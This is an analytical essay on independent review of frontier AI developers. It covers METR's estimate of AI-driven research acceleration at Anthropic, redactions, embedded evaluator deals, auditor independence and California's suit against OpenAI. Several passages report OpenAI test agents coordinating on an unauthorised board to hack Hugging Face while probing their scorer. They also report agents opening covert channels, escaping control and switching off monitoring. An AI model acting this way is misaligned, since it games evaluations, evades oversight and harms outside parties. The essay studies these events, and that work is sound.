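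Anthropic had newer models that it had not released. The Indian Express reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Their scores continued to rise at the faster pace. Anthropic had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card, or technical document, that it published with Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included the newer models.

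The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The more useful finding was that the faster pace had continued after Mythos. Outsiders could not have established this from released products, because Anthropic had not yet put the later models on sale and might never do so.

Even released models are becoming harder to assess. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

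### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Taken literally, this means AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and that it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

METR's firmest conclusion was that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not explain the acceleration. It checked this because developers have traditionally made better models by using more computing power. In interviews, staff described AI mostly as an assistant, and METR found their accounts consistent with a doubling of the pace. METR also concluded that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

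Reasoning by elimination cannot rule out a cause that nobody considered. METR may have had stronger reasons for its estimate, but Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted them.

In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered quickly and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

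METR had seen the same difficulty in a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The workers said AI made them a median of three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. A programmer who finishes a job in a third of the time may have picked an easier job, or may spend the saved time on less important work.

Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. He had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

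Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, worked in the opposite direction, asking how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and only progress from better methods has sped up. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, better methods must now supply three times as much as before for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

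Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not grown faster, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers must keep speeding up to hold the new pace.

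Her result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which she found surprising, but it depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress had become 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same steps would give 1.8 times as many discoveries and a little over three times as much labour. The agreement between her rough calculation and an informal poll therefore only weakly supports both.

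METR and Anthropic's staff agreed that AI had not yet made highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. KSL, an American broadcaster, reported that researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that this might happen soon.

### Anthropic's account of itself

METR had been checking Anthropic's risk reports for a year before this assessment. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic argued in its report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had sent METR a revised version by the time METR published its review, and METR expected the public text to change to match.

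The most critical review came from METR in May 2026. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it, which relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the wording of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

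METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the evidence in the report alone. It was persuaded by what people had learned since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

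METR's other objection in May was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's autumn assessment found what looks like such a speedup.

Anthropic's next risk report, covering February to July, came out in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. An outside auditor would look for this kind of lapse, but the public learned of it from Anthropic.

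Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors, can also request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its assessment.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. KSL reported that METR, which had also seen a private version, judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

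| Source | What the figure covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Research with AI compared with research without it | Significant, but less than 2 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card, September | Progress at Anthropic | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress at Anthropic, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR, main calculation | Progress at Anthropic, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
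| METR, other methods | The same, analysed in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers | Models from Anthropic and its rivals | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The August claim is not plainly false, even by METR's later figures. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, research was going about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, which is still less than double. A developer can therefore publish a defensible sentence that leaves readers with too low an estimate, and in this case only someone with the private version could see that it had.

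The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because the promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* to delay some models become relevant when the pace doubles. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI.

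In early November Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

Her reading may be right, but METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 20% above that average, 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest. On the other hand, Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling to meet the threshold, and METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration. Anthropic currently decides which comparison counts.

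### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the public version, METR included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR itself thinks ideal. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Its absence therefore keeps other experts from arguing for a different conclusion, as well as from confirming METR's. According to thezvi, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so economists who think scarce computing power will stop an acceleration cannot test their view against Anthropic's data.

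Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them would help rivals go faster. The second argument is strong for technical methods but weaker for estimates of speed, because a competitor learns little about how to speed up from knowing that Anthropic has, although the news might frighten it into taking more risks. KSL reported that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

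An earlier METR project suggests that redactions matter more for some subjects than for others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run without permission, and all four companies took part in the study. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A company can discuss how it guards against rogue agents without revealing much of its commercial advantage, which is the speed of its research and the reasons for that speed.

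McCandlish said in his statement, which ETV Bharat reprinted, that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its scaling policy. That analysis could include some of what the company withheld from METR's report. It would make Anthropic more transparent, but it would not count as verification unless outsiders could check it against the same internal data.

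No outsider has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI's research speed. Judging whether Anthropic is gaining on its closest rival therefore means comparing an in-depth but partly undisclosed estimate for Anthropic with evidence that comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

### The Hugging Face breach

Outsiders have also looked closely at an attack by OpenAI's agents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

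OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR, which called its investigation "brief" in the title, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had already traced the attack to its own agents, so METR's main contribution was to examine how and why they had acted together. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to figure out how the test's automated scorer worked. Many people, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, had described the attack as a search for an answer key.

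A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by locking the answers away, but that won't be enough if the agents are investigating the scorer, because they may probe any system that might reveal how it judges them. A company also has a reason to prefer the explanation that agents are stealing answers, because that problem is easier to fix. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so readers did not have to rely on the company's account alone.

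The volume of records limited what any investigator could do in the time available. One person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks. METR published just over five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. Five or six people reading full-time could have finished by then, but an ordinary review team would have to sample the messages or let AI sort them, as the researchers did in the sabotage tests on Claude. In those tests, the automated summary missed two of the three saboteurs.

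Motive is harder still to establish. Investigators can read a model's written reasoning, but the model may act for reasons it does not write down. They can also count messages only on a board they have found. In September, agents in OpenAI's tests found other ways to communicate across barriers, so finding one channel does not rule out others.

### A leader that did not want to be checked

The breach happened on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had its own reasons to report it. OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long, and an investigator could compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's. Nobody outside a company has a similar record of its internal research. If a dominant developer doubled its research speed, or let one executive use its best model for private ends, no other company's systems would detect it.

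Anthropic also had reasons to be open. It was preparing to sell shares, its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down, and McCandlish cited METR's work as a good example of why evaluators are useful. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic had also given six METR employees office space and access to internal systems as embedded evaluators. They still have no access to the architecture, or basic design, of Anthropic's models.

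A hostile developer could have misled METR by exploiting any of the limits that Anthropic placed on the assessment. It could have refused the few requests that mattered most, or chosen two liaison staff who would steer the reviewers away from them. METR's best protection would have been the variety of its evidence. A developer that wanted to hide an acceleration would have had to alter benchmark scores, spending on agents and code counts so that they still agreed, and hope that none of the 15 interviewees contradicted them. That is difficult for a large company, but it would be easier for one that had replaced most of its researchers with AI and used the same AI systems to keep its records.

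METR also needed other companies to have built comparable models, both to calculate the 1.4 figure and to see that Anthropic had partly been catching up. If one developer were years ahead, its rivals' scores would be too low to help. The tests might fail too, since Anthropic's task-based tests had already saturated when its rivals were only months behind.

Time would be the hardest constraint. At Anthropic's estimated speed, METR's eleven-week review covered about five months of ordinary progress, and the company finished training at least one new model during the review. At ten times the normal speed, a review of the same length would cover more than two years of ordinary progress, and its findings would be out of date by the time METR published them.

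## Who chooses, pays and can silence the reviewers

METR published its findings even though Anthropic controlled its access and could remove its evidence. A less scrupulous reviewer might have written whatever pleased the company. The best evidence on how much such arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant picked its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for some plants, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

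Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen by lot, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to remeasure a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result does not depend on the reform attracting more honest firms.

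The plants then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish, made most of the cuts. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we cannot tell whether random assignment, central payment or the re-checks mattered most.

### Four questions about independence

The Gujarat experiment suggests asking who picks and pays the reviewer. AI reviews also raise the question of who sets the scope and who controls what the reviewer publishes. In Gujarat, the rules set the scope and the plants could not edit the audits, but AI developers negotiate both the scope and what the reviewer can publish.

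Payment matters less in AI reviews than it did in Gujarat, because the leading nonprofit reviewers refuse developers' money. But they still need developers to give them access. A reviewer that isn't invited back can't do its work, so it has much the same reason to avoid offending the company as a Gujarat auditor had.

Re-checks would also be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chimney with a standard instrument. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If two teams reached different conclusions about a model, nobody could be sure whether one was biased or both had honestly tested it in different ways. Reviewers' independence therefore matters more for AI, because a slanted report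 is harder to catch afterwards.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a programme involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that examines their internal workings.

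| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and unfinished versions, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unfinished versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
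| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw written reasoning; selected tests; approved staff | A report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by examining models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

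OpenAI picked all four organisations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it also approves the individual staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would vet outsiders before giving them access to its most valuable files, but the same power would let OpenAI turn away a known critic.

Among the assessors, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. Goodfire is closer to a contractor. The blogger thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the possibility of a later sale still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

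OpenAI's control matters most in setting the scope of the assessment. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's AI agents might misbehave. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than that proposal. METR may set its own priorities within the one training run, but it can't choose another to examine. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organizations agreeing on what it should cover.

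Apollo has already complained about the pilot's scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, the pilot would answer much less than Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed. That plan included checking whether models had tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, which can't be learned from one part of one model's training.

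thezvi points out a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The scopes cover how models behave and how well certain tests and monitors work. They do not ask whether managers followed the company's rules when a test went badly.

The industry has deliberately left such choices to developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends that developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. Developers know their systems best, so this is sensible advice for an honest company, but a dishonest one could choose times and depths at which assessors would miss a problem.

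OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It plans a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks with Transluce in early 2027. The programme may well satisfy the voluntary White House accord of September, which asked companies to work with an independent outside evaluator but did not ask for employee-like access.

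### Talking to staff

Interviews matter because employees know which records are misleading and which questions nobody has asked. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale.

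Apollo also works under an *attestation* rule. It can't publish something it learned from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in March. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs, it can publish. If it has no logs for March, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

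The rule has a good purpose, since employees can be mistaken and reviewers should not publish rumours. Reviewers in other fields would normally test a rumour by asking a second employee, but Apollo's team could do so only if that employee was on the approved list. Even then, two matching accounts might not count as independent proof.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he said a manager had told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.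 Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It did not specify what the three had shared. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

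The accounts conflict on motive, and outsiders can't resolve that without seeing OpenAI's investigation, though both could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to help a reviewer has to decide every day what to share, and he could break a rule while doing that job honestly, especially if the rule was vague.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals make reviewers' work harder. Employees now know that a colleague may have been fired for contact with an outside reviewer, but they do not know exactly what he did. In a post on X quoted by CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his explanation of the dismissals. But the November rules give nervous employees little reason to come forward, because they require Apollo to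 tell OpenAI about unapproved contacts.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month earlier. UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the six embedded METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

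It did not offer these terms at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October, ten days before the announcement about METR, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. The change shows that a developer can quickly give reviewers real freedom, but also that this freedom depends on what the developer wants.

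Anthropic gives its other reviewers less freedom. It sorts reviewers into three tiers. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

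New reviewers make mistakes, which is a reason to check their drafts. But those who hope for better access have an incentive not to upset the company that grants it, much as Gujarat's auditors had an incentive to keep their customers.

The small size of the review team is another problem. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He argued that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of their time keeping up with them. Rotation also matters because examiners who work beside the same people for years may come to share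 their view of the company.

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, whereas METR was to use its own money. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from a pool or from governments.

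Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint group to sell Claude to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. On the day Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on conflicts of interest. They wrote that, at a minimum, evaluators should not be owned or governed by leading AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the condition about other business.

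Accenture's defenders could reply that it is too large to need Anthropic's money. Its annual revenue is about $70bn, so even $200m a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of the total. It also has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

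The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows that a reviewer's size does not guarantee its independence. In 2000 it earned about $25m from auditing the energy company Enron and $27m from other services to it, together well under 1% of its revenue. It still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, because the partners in its Houston office depended on Enron's business even though the firm as a whole did not. After Enron collapsed, the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. At Accenture, a similar danger would arise if people whose careers depended on selling Claude could influence the evaluators.

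According to AFP, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubts METR's independence because of its connections with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Refusing their money does not prevent friendships in a small field, but it removes the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors.

### The right to say what is missing

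Developers want to protect secrets, and reviewers want readers to know when secrecy has weakened a report. One compromise lets the developer remove evidence but lets the reviewer say publicly that the developer did so. Apollo calls this *meta-transparency*. The terms varied widely in 2026.

| Review | What the company could remove | What the reviewer could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Sensitive information, from a summary of a 61-page report | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
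| METR on the Hugging Face attack, August | Any non-public information | Whether it believed important material was missing that the two sides had not agreed how to describe |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Confidential information | That material is missing, and how this affects the conclusions |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Limited categories, such as customer data | What kind of material is missing, and whether METR agrees with its removal |

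The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the first of these arrangements, which METR and Redwood said they expected to improve on. METR (2026) explained the terms of its Hugging Face investigation and said that OpenAI had also commented on drafts, after which METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of those edits may have made the text more accurate, but readers can't tell how much the company's comments softened it.

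An example shows how much readers learn from a notice of redaction. Suppose reviewers find damaging evidence in 20 of every 100 reviews, and the company always removes it. The company also removes harmless trade secrets from 20 of the other 80. If reviewers can't mention redactions, readers can't tell which reports were redacted, and can only assume that each has a 20% chance of omitting damaging evidence. If reviewers can mention them, 40 reports carry a notice, and half of those omit damaging evidence. Readers also know that the other 60 had nothing removed.

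If the company removed something from every report, every report would carry a notice and the chance would be back to 20%. Notices are therefore informative only when redactions are rare, which is a reason to prefer Anthropic's short list of categories to OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information. It also helps if the reviewer can explain how much the missing material matters, as METR did when Anthropic removed most of its best evidence about the speed-up.

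A notice can't replace the evidence, because other experts can't test a conclusion against material they haven't seen. A reviewer also can't give notice of material it doesn't know about. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should embarrass OpenAI if it refuses too much. But Transluce can't request a file it doesn't know exists, and it will learn of fewer files if it can talk only to approved staff.

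Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but it also can't publish results on such models, even if it finds that they deceive users more often than the released models do. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is much better than sending them only to managers, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

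Developers could fill some of the gap by letting another organisation read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Readers could then rely on two separate judgements without the company publishing any secrets. The engineers' re-checks in Gujarat played a similar role.

### When there is only one client

All these arrangements would be weaker if one developer dominated. Gujarat's reform worked by making an auditor's next job independent of the last report. When several developers hire reviewers, a reviewer who offends one can still work for the others. If a reviewer has ten equally valuable clients and a critical report carries a 20% risk of losing the client concerned, the expected loss is 2% of its income, compared with 20% if that client is its only one.

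Reviewers could have fewer clients even without a dominant developer. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR could still send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, each reviewer could have only one client at a time.

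Pooled funding would also stop working as intended if one developer supplied all the money. When five developers contribute, it is hard for any one of them to punish a reviewer. A pool with a single contributor would be little different from paying reviewers directly, unless the developer could not stop paying and had no say in who received the money. Government funding would avoid this problem, as long as the officials in charge did not depend on the developer.

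Nonprofits that refuse payment from a developer would still be open to pressure if they used its computing for free. OpenAI has compensated assessors with money or subsidised computing, and neither depended on the results, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures. Suppose a nonprofit raises $5m a year in donations and uses $10m of free computing from a developer. It can truthfully say that it accepts no money from the developer, yet the developer supplies two-thirds of its resources and could withdraw them by not renewing the nonprofit's account.

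Cotra warns that reviewers would also depend on the dominant developer's AI for their own work. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. It delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, although it judged them much less reliable than human researchers. A reviewer who lost access to the best AI would do all their work more slowly, including reviews of other companies.

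With only one developer, reviewers would also lose their best argument for better terms, which is that a rival already offers them. Altman made his September pledge in response to Anthropic's, and Anthropic's October agreement with METR showed that a leading developer could give outsiders employee-level access. Critics of OpenAI's November programme could point to both. A lone developer could truthfully say that no company had offered more.

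Individual reviewers would also have fewer options. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods, a common way to stop reviewers from moving straight into jobs at the companies they review. A reviewer can accept this while she is free to work for a competitor. If only one company did leading research, she couldn't join that research until the cooling-off period ended, so fewer experts would volunteer. Without the rule, she would be reviewing the only company she might later want to join.

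A dominant developer, however, would risk less by being open, so it could publish more than Anthropic does now. Its customers would have nowhere else to go after a bad report, and rivals several years behind might struggle to use its secrets. But with no close rivals to win customers from, it would also gain little from a good report, so it might not invite reviewers at all.

Someone other than the developer would then have to run the arrangement. A public body could choose reviewers by lot, pay them, buy computing for them at a price fixed in advance, and assign a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would reproduce most of the Gujarat reform for a single client. The re-checks would be the hardest part to reproduce, because the engineers in Gujarat brought their own instruments, while the second team would still be working on the developer's servers.

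## Who acts when a reviewer finds a problem

METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast the company's research was speeding up, but it could not make Anthropic correct the report or slow down. A second team repeating METR's tests, as engineers repeated tests in Gujarat, would have had no more power. The plants in Gujarat cut their emissions because a regulator could punish them.

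Leverage over a developer usually comes from something it needs, such as customers, money, staff, legal permission or electricity. A dominant developer depends less on any one outsider for most of these.

### What a developer needs from others

When one developer dominates, customers are the first to lose their leverage over it. A bank that reads a damning audit can cancel its contract if another company sells a comparable system, but it will probably keep the one it has if the next-best system is years behind.

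Investors have leverage while a developer needs their money, so a firm that pays for its data centres out of revenue can largely ignore them. A government may also overrule them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 while the board investigated reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The directors also had a commercial motive, because Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of the resignation. But a board that wanted to remove the head of a dominant AI developer after a bad audit might face similar political pressure.

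An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that fails an audit, or charge it more, without waiting for a court. This works best for accidents common enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a severe nuclear accident, so in 1957 the United States Congress capped the liability of power-plant operators, which weakened the pressure on them from insurers. A dominant AI developer could ask for a similar cap, and it could pay for ordinary accidents itself instead of buying insurance.

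Staff can resign or report their employer. California's SB 53 protects AI workers who disclose safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would create a confidential channel for anyone to report an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill would not protect an employee who used the channel and then lost her job, although an earlier draft of it would have. Staff will also matter less as AI takes over their work.

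Courts, regulators and governments that control chips and power supplies keep their legal powers however far ahead a developer gets. Their leverage is strongest when the developer wants something from them. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to move more control from its nonprofit to its for-profit arm, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and with other nonprofit groups. It still needed the two officials' approval for a revised plan, and they used that leverage to press it on child safety, as WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reported. OpenAI has since completed the restructuring, so the two officials can no longer withhold approval, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has now turned to the courts.

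### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made misleading promises about safety. The state claims that this conduct created a public nuisance and violated its Unfair Competition Law.

California's complaint against OpenAI cites more than 80 occasions in testing when the company's agents escaped its control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News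 that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants fines of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000, or about six minutes of the revenue it expects this year. A judge could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. More importantly, the state also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change how it works, and the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

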